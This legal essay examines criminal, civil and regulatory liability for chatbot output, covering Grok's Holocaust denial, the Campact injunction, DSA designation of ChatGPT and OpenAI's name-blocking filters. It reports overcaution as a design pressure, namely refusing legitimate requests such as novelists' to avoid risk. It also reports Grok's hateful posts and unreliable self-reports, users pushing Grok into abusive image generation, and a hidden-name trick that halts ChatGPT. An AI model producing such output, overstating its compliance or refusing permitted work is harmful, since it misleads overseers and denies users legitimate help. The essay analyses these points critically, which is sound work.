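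### Whoever runs the account

The account operator is often the developer, as with Grok on X, but a newspaper could connect a rented model to its own account and let it answer readers. The operator makes the replies public and can delete them. It does not know about a hateful reply until somebody notices it. Once a complaint arrives with a link, somebody at the operator reads the exact words and decides whether to leave them online.

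This is probably the best way to prosecute a company's staff, because it doesn't require any theory about a model's intent. But under section 13 of the German code, failing to prevent a result is criminal only if a person was legally responsible for preventing it and the failure is equivalent to a positive act. An operator may also reasonably doubt whether a post is illegal, as the yellow-star cases show. And the prosecutor has a weak case against an operator that deletes posts promptly, as xAI did with many of the July posts.

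### Company officers

Executives decide what a chatbot is for and how much to spend on safeguards, and the Framework Decision allows states to prosecute them alongside the company. The argument against prosecuting them is that they are too far removed from the output. A chief executive who approved a provocative style has not approved a particular denial of the Holocaust, and owning a company is not an offence. A prosecutor would need evidence that an executive knew of such outputs and accepted them, or had refused a fix.

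French press law offers another route by ranking the possible offenders. For an online service, the publication director comes first if the message was fixed before the public received it. Otherwise the author is responsible or, if there is no author to prosecute, the "producer", meaning the person who set up the service. A chatbot's reply is not fixed in advance and has no human author, so the producer is the natural candidate. However, courts developed that role for services such as discussion forums, and none appears to have applied it to a chatbot. The same rules generally exclude companies from prosecution for press offences, so prosecutors would usually have to charge an individual.

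Many of the people who make these decisions work in the United States. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that German law applied to an Australian citizen who had put Holocaust denial on a foreign server, because users in Germany could read the text and it was capable of disturbing the peace there (BGH, *Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet*, 2001). Schiemann (2018), in *Volksverhetzende Inhalte im Internet*, describes the ruling as controversial and the reach of German law over online speech as disputed. Germany's criminal code now has a rule for people who spread hateful content into Germany from abroad, but it covers only German nationals and people whose livelihood is based in Germany. To prosecute an American engineer in California, a prosecutor would have to rely on the 2000 ruling and would still need to get the engineer to Germany.

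### The Paris investigation

French prosecutors have gone furthest towards testing these questions. They began investigating X in early 2025 after complaints by members of parliament, according to *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (Morales, 2026). At first, the investigation concerned X's algorithms, not Grok.

The investigation then widened, and when police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, it included Grok's alleged Holocaust denial, Indonesia Tribune reported. After Musk missed his questioning on 20 April, the prosecutor's office announced the judicial investigation on 7 May, which put investigating judges in charge. According to Reuters, the judges can place Musk and the others under formal investigation by summoning them, or by issuing a warrant if they fail to appear.

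The latest reported step is the deputy prosecutor's public call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Noude identifies her as Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris cybercrime section, whose book *Cybercombattante* was due out on 2 September.

Only the Holocaust denial allegation concerns Grok's text. The allegations about sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material concern images, and those about algorithms and fraudulent data concern how X operates. Reuters' account of the May announcement did not mention Holocaust denial, so that allegation may be a small part of the case. The European Commission is investigating Grok separately under the DSA.

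If the judges do pursue the denial, the offence should be fairly easy to establish, because Grok posts in public and Article 24 bis does not require incitement. Connecting a person with the post will be harder. Evidence that someone at X or xAI knew about the denial and left it online would help the prosecutor most. A trial could also end in convictions or acquittals over images and data without settling who is legally responsible for a chatbot's words.

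### Five requests in three countries

Words that would be criminal if used for one purpose can be lawful for another, such as a school exercise. The table gives the likely legal position of a user who asks a chatbot for a text and then uses it as described.

| Request | Germany | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denialist pamphlet to hand out | Illegal as soon as the user has it produced for distribution | Illegal once the user distributes it | Lawful |
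| A denier's words, quoted for a history lesson | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| A translation of a denialist speech | Lawful for research or reporting, illegal as propaganda | Depends on whether the user publicly endorses the speech | Lawful |
| A villain's speech in a novel | Usually lawful | Usually lawful | Lawful |
| Labelled examples for a hate-speech detector | Lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful |

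Under German law, the answers depend largely on an exception for civic education, countering unconstitutional activities, art, science, research, teaching, and reporting on current or historical events. The exception applies to the offences of spreading hateful content, denying the Holocaust and glorifying Nazi rule. It does not apply to incitement to hatred under subsection 1, so a defendant charged with that offence has to rely on its wording or on the constitution. France's Article 24 bis has no list of exempt purposes, so a French court would have to decide whether the person was contesting the crimes at all. A teacher who quotes a denier to refute him is not contesting them.

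In the pamphlet case, the offence depends on the user's purpose, which the developer usually doesn't share. German law punishes someone who produces content to help another person spread it, but a developer whose safeguards failed did not act for that purpose. A developer would be in a weaker legal position if it advertised its chatbot to extremists as a tool for writing uncensored propaganda.

One precedent on translation is the case of Günter Deckert, the leader of a German far-right party, who in 1991 interpreted a talk by Fred Leuchter, an American Holocaust denier. Deckert also told the audience that he supported Leuchter's claims, according to JTA's *German court convicts neo-Nazi who denied the Holocaust occurred*. A Mannheim court gave him a one-year suspended sentence for incitement and other offences. The Federal Court of Justice set the judgment aside in 1994 because the lower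 court had not sufficiently established that he identified with Nazi ideology. The Mannheim court convicted him again that June, and public outcry over the case helped lead Germany to make Holocaust denial a specific offence later that year.

The case against Deckert was much stronger because he added his own comments to the translation. A chatbot that translates Leuchter's speech for a historian adds no endorsement, but if it introduces the translation by saying that Leuchter makes a convincing case, it has produced a new denial that the historian did not ask for. This again raises the problem of intent, because neither the historian nor the developer meant to endorse anything.

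The novel is harder for a developer to judge than for a court. A court can read the whole book and see that a villain is speaking. The chatbot's output may contain only two pages of hateful speech, and a user who wants a pamphlet can claim to be writing a novel. If he posts the speech under his own name without the story around it, the exception for art is unlikely to protect him. The developer did not know he would do this when the chatbot replied, so it should not be criminally liable, but it may refuse novelists anyway to be safe.

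A research team building a hate-speech detector might ask a chatbot for 5,000 labelled sentences, some hateful and some merely rude. In Germany this should fall under the exception for research and probably also the one for defence against unconstitutional activities. The team also isn't producing the sentences in order to spread them. If it later puts the whole collection on a public website, it makes the hateful sentences available to everyone and has to rely on the research exception. Sharing the collection only with other research groups would carry less risk.

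## Duties to manage risk across a whole service

Prosecutors in Paris must identify a person responsible for Grok's alleged Holocaust denial to convict anyone over it. A regulator can enforce the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) without identifying such a person, because the act's strictest duties concern how a company runs its service.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a month about named people and invents a crime in one answer out of 100,000. That makes 1,000 false accusations a month, and Anna Keller's lawsuit would be about one of them. Most of the other people accused will never find out, and few of those who do will sue, so damages make the developer pay for only a small part of the harm. A duty to assess and reduce risk covers all 1,000 accusations, even if nobody complains, but it doesn't compensate Keller. A developer that takes reasonable precautions and cuts the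 number to 200 may have met this duty, although each of those 200 people could still sue.

PPC Land's *Systemic risk* makes a similar distinction. A single illegal post is a matter for moderators, but a service design that spreads such posts at scale is a systemic risk.

### How hate-speech and defamation law enter the DSA

Article 3(h) of the DSA, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, as long as the national law is compatible with EU law. The act has no list of forbidden statements of its own. Because the definition applies whatever the subject of the law, it covers breaches of Germany's section 130 and France's Article 24 bis, as well as breaches of the civil rules that Keller would rely on. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, name illegal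 hate speech as an example in the version published by the Council of the European Union. They don't name defamation, but the definition is easily wide enough to include it.

National offences apply together with their national conditions. German courts won't convict someone of Holocaust denial for a private exchange between two people, so a chatbot's denial to one adult in Cologne may not be illegal content. The same denial posted by Grok on X is very probably illegal content.

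Intent is a harder issue, because a developer could argue that a text breaks a criminal statute only if somebody intentionally commits the offence, and that nobody does so when a model writes the text by itself. But Article 3(h) is about information, and the recitals describe hate speech as information that can itself be illegal. A regulator could probably treat the denial as illegal content without identifying an offender, which would avoid the main difficulty prosecutors face. No court appears to have decided the point for a chatbot.

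Breaking the law of one member state is enough to make a text illegal content, even if most of the EU has no such rule. Article 34 requires companies to consider regional and linguistic differences when they assess risks. A developer that tested its chatbot only in English would miss most of the relevant cases.

### Why the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA's strictest duties apply only to services the European Commission has designated as very large. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation.

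The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function, up from the 120.4 million it disclosed in October 2025, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The newer figure is three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that search users are only part of ChatGPT's European user base.

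ChatGPT's user numbers were indisputable, but its classification as an online search engine was open to dispute. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and that returns results "in any format". Google's traditional results plainly fit this definition. ChatGPT is a less obvious fit because it writes an answer and sometimes cites pages. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, argued that "in any format" covers a written answer as well as a list of links. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, finds the classification defensible for the same reason, and because many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. He also notes that chatbots give no source for much of the information they process.

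The case is weaker on whether a chatbot is an "intermediary service". The DSA recognises three kinds, all of which handle information that users supply. Verfassungsblog argues that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' feedback. That seems strained, since nobody asked ChatGPT to store the sentence about Keller. Mast more candidly says that even ordinary search engines are a special case in a law written for companies that distribute other people's content, and that chatbots fit less well still because they also create their own.

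The European Commission's published reasoning is short. In its press release, the Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission had not yet published the decision itself when Mast commented on 2 September.

The other available label was "very large online platform", which the Commission gave to Reddit and Roblox on the same day. A platform stores what its users provide and disseminates it to the public at their request. An ordinary ChatGPT reply doesn't fit this definition, because it goes to one person and no user supplied it. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that a model's output is third-party material, for which platforms are protected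 from liability.

OpenAI would probably have gained less from that label than Stan implies, because the DSA's exemptions don't cover a company's own content. Google Search was already a designated search engine when LG München I held that the AI Overviews about two publishers were Google's own content. A developer can therefore have a duty to manage risk as an intermediary and still be liable as the author of the same reply.

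Under Article 33, OpenAI's new duties begin four months after the European Commission notifies it of the designation. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027. Until then, OpenAI must follow the lighter rules that apply to every search engine.

### What the company has to assess

Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service by the time the duties start, at least once a year after that, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks come in four groups:

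- the dissemination of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing, as well as gender-based violence

Invented criminal convictions belong in the first group and probably also in the second. The output that called a religious minority vermin belongs in both, and perhaps also in the third near an election. Companies must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. According to the recitals, they could consider how many people it affects and whether the harm is reversible. If an employer hires another bookkeeper because of an invented conviction, it will not usually dismiss her when the truth comes out, so even a rare error may deserve attention.

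The recitals also ask companies to look at misleading content that is lawful but contributes to a systemic risk. If a chatbot kept hinting, in careful language, that a minority was behind a crime wave, its output might never be illegal, but its developer would still have to consider the pattern. The duty therefore covers much more text than criminal or defamation law does. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the listed topics as broad and ambiguous, which gives a company considerable freedom to decide what to look for.

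A serious assessment of false accusations might start with several thousand real people, some with criminal records and most without. The developer would ask the chatbot about each of them in several languages and count both the convictions it invented and the real ones it denied or refused to discuss. People who share a name with a convicted criminal would need their own sample because they are at particular risk. Mast expects such laboratory experiments to play a larger part for chatbots than for ordinary search engines, since developers already run them. He adds that the assessment should also look at how people in the EU use the service. That seems right, because a tester may not think to ask whether to rent a flat to Keller.

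### What it has to do about the risks

Under Article 35, the company must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The article lists options OpenAI can choose from, such as changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, handling complaints faster and giving users more information. To address Keller's problem, OpenAI could make the chatbot search before it says someone committed a crime, recheck such answers against their sources, or set up a complaints procedure that reaches someone who can stop a particular falsehood.

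A warning below the text box also gives users information. Such warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit in Georgia, but warnings alone would be a weak answer here. A regulator would ask whether the warning reduces the harm, and the warning would be ineffective if testing showed that employers believe the accusation anyway.

Refusing to discuss people at all would prevent false accusations, but it would also block accurate answers about a minister's conviction for corruption. Article 35 of the DSA requires companies to give particular consideration to how their measures affect fundamental rights, and the recitals single out freedom of expression. Over-refusal could therefore count against a company in the same assessment as false accusations. Defamation law doesn't penalize over-refusal, since a user who can't get a true answer about a minister has no claim against the chatbot's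 developer. But the DSA sets no numerical limit on either error, and a cautious company may well conclude that regulators and newspapers will notice a hateful answer sooner than an unnecessary refusal.

### Who checks the company's work

A company that assesses its own risks has an incentive to find few. Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. The audit opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the company has a month to report what it will change or justify leaving things as they are.

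Some duties are easier to audit than others. An auditor needs little more than a dated record to check that OpenAI tested its chatbot before launching a feature. But to decide whether 200 false accusations a month are acceptable, the auditor has to judge the value of the service, with almost no precedent to go on.

Under Article 40, the Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can demand the data they need to check compliance. They can also require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Researchers can request data to study systemic risks if the regulator grants them "vetted" status. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security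 or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

Vermeulen and Lemoine add that Article 40(12) lets other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, use whatever is publicly accessible on the service's interface. That right is useful on X, where Grok's replies are posts, but much less so for ChatGPT, whose replies are mostly private. Vetted access could be more useful there, though conversation records contain sensitive details about users, so OpenAI would have good reason to resist handing them over in bulk.

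None of this would let Keller find out who read the accusation against her, but a study that found a high rate of invented convictions would help her show that the developer knew, or should have known, about the problem. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using vetted access to examine whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

### What non-compliance costs

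The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. By comparison, no court has yet awarded defamation damages against a chatbot developer. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties, order interim measures during an investigation and demand an action plan afterwards. If the company still doesn't fix the problem, the Commission can start a procedure to block the service.

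Such measures take time. Verfassungsblog estimates that a typical investigation lasts 18 to 24 months, during which a developer might replace its model several times. The cost of compliance is more predictable than a fine. The same article cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million, by a research centre tied to the technology industry, to €260 million a year, by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Those estimates cover all of a platform's duties and were not made for chatbots, so they are a poor guide to the cost of preventing false accusations. They do suggest that the DSA's first effect on most companies will be spending on staff, testing and auditors.

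### Which conversations the designation covers

In a statement to PYMNTS, quoted in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, OpenAI said that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". It did not describe ChatGPT as a whole this way. Stan, citing reporting by Politico, writes that the designation covers retrieval but not most conversation. The DSA's risk duties should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

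The broader view depends on Article 34, which requires a company to assess its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. The table shows how the two readings apply to questions about Keller and the religious minority.

| What happens | Search only | Chat as a related system |
|---|---|---|
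| A user asks about Keller's record, and ChatGPT searches the web | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT answers the same question from memory | Probably not covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT searches, then answers a follow-up question about her honesty without searching again | First answer covered, second doubtful | Both covered |
| A user asks for a leaflet calling the minority vermin, and ChatGPT writes it without searching | Probably not covered | Covered |

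The narrow reading has decent support in the text. Under Article 2, the DSA applies only to intermediary services, and under the recitals, when a company offers several services, the rules cover only those within their scope. An answer from memory passes on nothing that a user or a website supplied. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which is a precedent of sorts. And if "related" meant only belonging to the same app, the limits of the definition in Article 3(j) would hardly matter.

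The Snapchat comparison is imperfect, however. A social network and a messaging service can run separately, whereas the same model usually writes ChatGPT's answers with and without a search. The model's tendency to guess about private people comes from training and appears in both kinds of answer. The mixed conversation is particularly hard to divide, because the retrieved article about Keller is still in the model's context when it answers the follow-up. The user may not notice which answer came from a search. The Commission seems to want room for the broader reading, since it announced powers to examine the functions behind the service and "where applicable, any related system".

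The strongest position probably lies between the two. The model is clearly a system related to the search service, so OpenAI should have to assess how it was trained, what instructions it receives and how often it invents accusations. It is less clear that the company must assess risks that arise only in conversations without a search, such as a user getting ChatGPT to write hateful leaflets. This compromise would be enough for many purposes, because a model trained not to guess about Keller will guess less with or without search. But it would leave a gap for output filters, since OpenAI could switch them on for searches and leave them off for everything else.

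The narrow reading would also give developers an incentive to make their chatbots search less often, because doing so could reduce their duties. But answers from memory are more likely to be wrong about obscure people. Developers are unlikely to limit search as a general policy because it is commercially valuable, but the incentive could affect decisions about individual features.

MLex reported that European lawmakers from several parties have asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps. The courts may eventually have to decide. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to face designation once they pass the threshold, so the answer will affect more companies than OpenAI. He suggests that the EU's AI Act could deal with risks in the model while the DSA deals with the service as people use it,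 though the boundary between the two laws is also unsettled.

### Grok and X

Grok comes under the DSA through X, which is already a designated platform and where Grok answers in public. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the Commission took the view in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into a designated service. Article 34 concerns illegal content disseminated "through" a service, whether or not a user wrote it. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 therefore seems to be the kind of risk that X should have assessed.

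None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle also studied the legal and technical links between X and the three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. Her argument is convincing at least for the replies that Grok posts on X, which reach readers in the same way as any other post. The case shows a weakness in self-assessment, because a company can leave its most troublesome feature out of the report and face consequences only if a regulator pursues the omission.

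The Commission investigation that Vergnolle describes was still pending when she wrote on 3 December 2026, and it concerns sexual images, not hate speech. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and she cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a low risk. The Commission does not appear to have made any finding under the DSA about the Hitler posts or about Holocaust denial, which French prosecutors are pursuing under criminal law.

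A decision on the images could still matter for hate speech. If the Commission holds that Grok is part of X or a related system, X will have to assess all of Grok's risks, including those from text. The rest of the decision will be less useful as a precedent. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal throughout the EU, and a company has no respectable reason to let its chatbot make them. With text, X could appeal to differences between national laws, satire and the value of blunt political debate. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve with contested content if they fail where the illegality is clearest.

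The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in late 2025, followed a two-year investigation. It was for failures of transparency and is unrelated to either matter. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks as a deceptive design that could expose users to scams. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, accusing the Commission of overreach. The Commission has yet to fine anyone for what a chatbot wrote, and when it does, it may have to defend the decision against the US government as well as the company.

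### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Parliament wrote it mainly for search services and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that searches many websites resembles a search service. Hateful text that a user copies from a chatbot to a social network counts as user content. A chatbot that answers one person without searching the web fits neither category well. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that both the British act and the DSA had so far left such chatbots in a "grey zone".

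The two laws differ more in what they treat as illegal. Under the British act, content is illegal only if it amounts to a criminal offence, such as stirring up racial or religious hatred. Defamation doesn't qualify, because Parliament abolished criminal libel in England in 2009. Keller's invented conviction would therefore count as illegal content under the DSA but not under the British duties, and in England she would have to rely on her own lawsuit.

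The British act also addresses intent: when a company judges whether a bot's content is illegal, section 192 requires it to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. German and French law don't specify whose state of mind matters. The British rule works well for a propagandist who runs a network of fake accounts, but for Grok's Hitler posts it points to the engineers at xAI, who may not have intended them.

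### China's limits on both kinds of error

China directly regulates what chatbots say. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit services offered to the Chinese public from generating content that promotes ethnic hatred or infringes a person's reputation. The same list covers subversion of state power and harm to the country's image. The provider is responsible as a producer of online content, so there is little room for dispute about whose statement it is. Keller and the religious minority could both invoke these rules, but any official could also invoke them against a truthful answer he or she disliked.

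A technical standard for these services sets out tests for compliance with the prohibitions. Developers give the chatbot one set of questions it should refuse and another it should answer, and the standard sets a numerical limit on errors in each. A chatbot that refused everything would fail the second test. European law has no equivalent, even though developers are supposed to consider both illegal content and freedom of expression under the DSA.

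The double test only measures whether the chatbot replies. A chatbot could pass by answering a question about a political scandal with the official account, which might tell a user no more than a refusal would. The result also depends on who writes the questions, since the test doesn't protect subjects that are in neither set. European regulators could adopt the method without the political prohibitions. For instance, they could ask a developer to publish how often its chatbot invents a conviction for someone like Keller and how often it refuses to report a real one.

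## Court orders, corrections and bans

The DSA deals with how often a chatbot accuses people falsely, but Anna Keller mainly wants the chatbot to stop accusing her. She could ask a court to forbid the claim that she was convicted of fraud, or complain to a data protection authority. In some countries the authorities could also block individual posts or the whole chatbot.

| Measure | What it demands of the developer | What it leaves open |
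|---|---|---|
| Order not to repeat a statement | Keep the claim out of future answers or pay a fine for each breach | The same mistake about other people |
| Duty to correct personal data | Take reasonable steps to correct or erase false information about a person | False claims about companies and associations |
| Order to block particular posts | Hide those posts in one country, if the developer also runs the platform | The same claim in the next post |
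| Ban on a service | Withdraw the chatbot or one of its features | Copies of the model outside the developer's control |

### Hamburg's order over Grok's claim about Campact

On 6 August 2025 Grok replied in German to a user on X with a list of organisations it described as heavily reliant on state funding. The list included Campact, a German campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Grok cited the news programme *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports as its sources. But Campact is financed by private donations, according to *LG Hamburg*, a report by the German technology news site heise online.

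Campact won an injunction from the regional court in Hamburg seven weeks after the post. LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025) prohibits xAI from making or spreading the claim. The judges held no oral hearing because the post was still online, but they gave xAI a chance to respond. Since the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had the burden of showing that it was true. The company submitted nothing, so the court treated the claim as false.

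It made no difference to the Hamburg court that an AI had written the post, because the court saw no reason to think that X users discount Grok's statements on that ground. Grok describes its statements as based on facts, so users will give them particular weight. This counted against xAI, whereas in Mark Walters's case in Georgia, what ChatGPT told the user about its limits helped OpenAI. The Hamburg court also held that xAI had adopted the claim as its own by presenting it on an account it operates.

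The court's reasoning takes up only a few paragraphs, and it went untested because xAI did not respond. The company did not argue, for instance, that it had no practical way to prevent the claim. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court based its jurisdiction on this particular post, which was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, and not on Grok's general availability in Germany. The order therefore offers little guidance on an English reply to a user in Texas.

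xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for each breach, as Google does under the Munich injunction. When heise online tested Grok after the order, the chatbot correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. Grok also wrote that it respected the law and had adjusted its responses. Like Gemini's account of its own bias, this statement is weak evidence, and Grok may have found news reports about the case. At the time, xAI could still contest the injunction, and the main proceedings were pending. No court appears to have published a later ruling.

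### Why "do not repeat this" is hard to obey

The Hamburg order reproduces Grok's whole post and underlines the words that xAI may not repeat. German courts usually extend such a ban to statements with the same core meaning, so "taxpayers finance Campact" would almost certainly breach it. It is harder to tell whether other sentences would. Grok might write that critics accuse Campact of taking public money, which attributes the accusation to somebody else but still spreads it. It might also write that Campact works with groups that receive federal grants, which could be true.

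A newspaper can comply with such an order by deleting the article and telling its staff, but a language model has no article to delete. It generates each answer anew from billions of numerical weights, and what it has learned is spread across them. Four Canadian privacy regulators examined the consequences in a joint investigation of ChatGPT, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada summarised in its *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). In their full findings, the regulators accepted that it may be "difficult, or almost impossible" for OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT never repeats a proven error.

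Even a very low error rate can lead to a breach. If xAI cut the chance of the false claim to one in 10,000 answers about Campact, and 10,000 people asked, the chance of at least one repetition would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, assuming the answers are independent. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, xAI would have to ask roughly 30,000 questions without seeing the claim once, then repeat the test after the next update to the model.

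Under German law, a court can impose the fine only if the company was at fault, so in practice an order against a developer works more like a duty to take effective precautions than an absolute ban. If Grok repeated the claim, xAI would have to explain what it had done to prevent this, and would probably lose if it had done nothing.

### Ways to remove a claim from a chatbot

The most thorough way to correct a false claim is to remove it from the training data and train a new model, but this is slow and expensive, and OpenAI has trouble even finding the data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a case in which someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person, and that it could search for a verified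 identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person. It offered to filter their verified data out of future training runs.

Retraining also fails to stop a false accusation that was never in the training data. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it now masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training. But when a user types in Keller's name, a model trained without it can still generate a false claim that she was convicted of a crime.

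Editing the existing model is quicker. The developer can fine-tune it, training it a little further on examples of the right answer, or directly change the weights that seem to connect a name with a claim. OpenAI says it may try fine-tuning when somebody proves an error. It does not consider reversing the effect of particular training text feasible, because each step of training depends on all the earlier ones and nothing records which text changed which weights.

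An edit may also fail to carry over to other questions. A model that has learned to answer "no" when asked whether Keller was convicted may still repeat the claim when a user asks in Polish or asks which local bookkeepers have been to prison. Editing seems best suited to a false claim that the model repeats consistently. Keller's conviction is the model's guess, and the crime may be fraud in one answer and theft in another, so there may be no single error to edit.

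In minutes, xAI could write a standing instruction telling Grok never to claim that Campact receives public money, and Grok could apply it to paraphrases and other languages. But models don't always follow instructions, especially in long conversations or when a user pushes against them. Thousands of such instructions would probably make each one less reliable. Instructions can also be lost by accident. xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on an update that had brought back old ones.

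If a chatbot searches the web, its developer can change what it finds. Blocking a website helps when that website is the source of a false accusation. In the Munich case, Google's AI had misread an accurate warning about other companies. Blocking the source would have been a poor remedy there because readers would have lost the warning.

OpenAI can respond to a correction request by prompting ChatGPT to search the web whenever somebody asks about that person, which adds sources instead of removing them. The Canadian regulators accepted this as part of an adequate way to correct outputs. It should work well for Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as imprisoned for bribery, because there are many accurate articles about him. It is less promising for Keller, a bookkeeper, because newspapers don't report that someone has no convictions, and the search may find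 a fraudster who shares her name.

The developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. A filter that looks for exact words misses paraphrases and translations. It may also block the correction, because "the claim that taxpayers finance Campact is false" contains the forbidden words. A filter that judges meaning, as Volokh proposed for known falsehoods, should do better but requires extra computation for every answer. Blocking a name altogether, as OpenAI has done, takes less computation but is far cruder.

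### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer. It showed an error message and ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer': ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* reported that the same happened whenever a prompt included the names Jonathan Turley or Jonathan Zittrain. Users soon found the same problem with the television journalist David Faber, Brian Hood, and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority.

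Hood's name was probably the first on the list. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about him, within the 28 days he had given it. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that the block on his name appeared about a month after he threatened to sue. Because the filter blocked his name and not just the false statements, it also prevented ChatGPT from telling users that he had helped to expose the bribery.

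OpenAI publicly explained only one of the names. It told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and by 3 December ChatGPT could write it again. Ars Technica inferred from Hood's case that the other blocks also followed complaints about false outputs. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name*, also thought legal risk might be the reason.

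That is plausible for Turley, since ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. But he had not sued, and he said that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI at the time and was not blocked, so OpenAI wasn't simply blocking everyone who sued it.

The blocks caused trouble for people who had nothing to do with the complaints. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not get help sorting a class list if it included a pupil called David Mayer. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, stopped a conversation by hiding the name in faint print in an image of an equation. A website owner could have kept ChatGPT from reading a page by putting a blocked name on it.

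The filter applied to ChatGPT but not to OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build the same models into their own products. Those products could still have produced the claim that Hood went to prison. Hood had no court order, but if he had won one like Campact's, the filter might not have satisfied it.

OpenAI has since developed something closer to what Hood asked for. It told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a specific detail about a public figure while leaving the accurate information available. It still keeps a blocklist for errors it can't correct, with filters that check the user's prompt and ChatGPT's answer for the person's verified details, such as a name.

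People with common names may get no help. OpenAI considers shared names when deciding on a request, and it corrects or blocks information only if it can verify that the information relates to the person asking. This avoids affecting other people called David Mayer, but an Anna Keller with several namesakes may be unable to prove that an answer is about her. The regulators identified this gap in their findings on OpenAI's older models. The federal commissioner still considered the correction issue conditionally resolved after OpenAI described its newer measures.

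### Holmen's right to accurate data

Keller can use European data protection law without relying on defamation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. The GDPR protects only living people, so Campact and the Munich publishers could not have used it.

The best-known test of this rule for chatbots concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. According to the *Complaint* (2025) filed on his behalf by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, he asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly, and their age gap almost correctly. When he complained to OpenAI, the company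 sent him a template answer.

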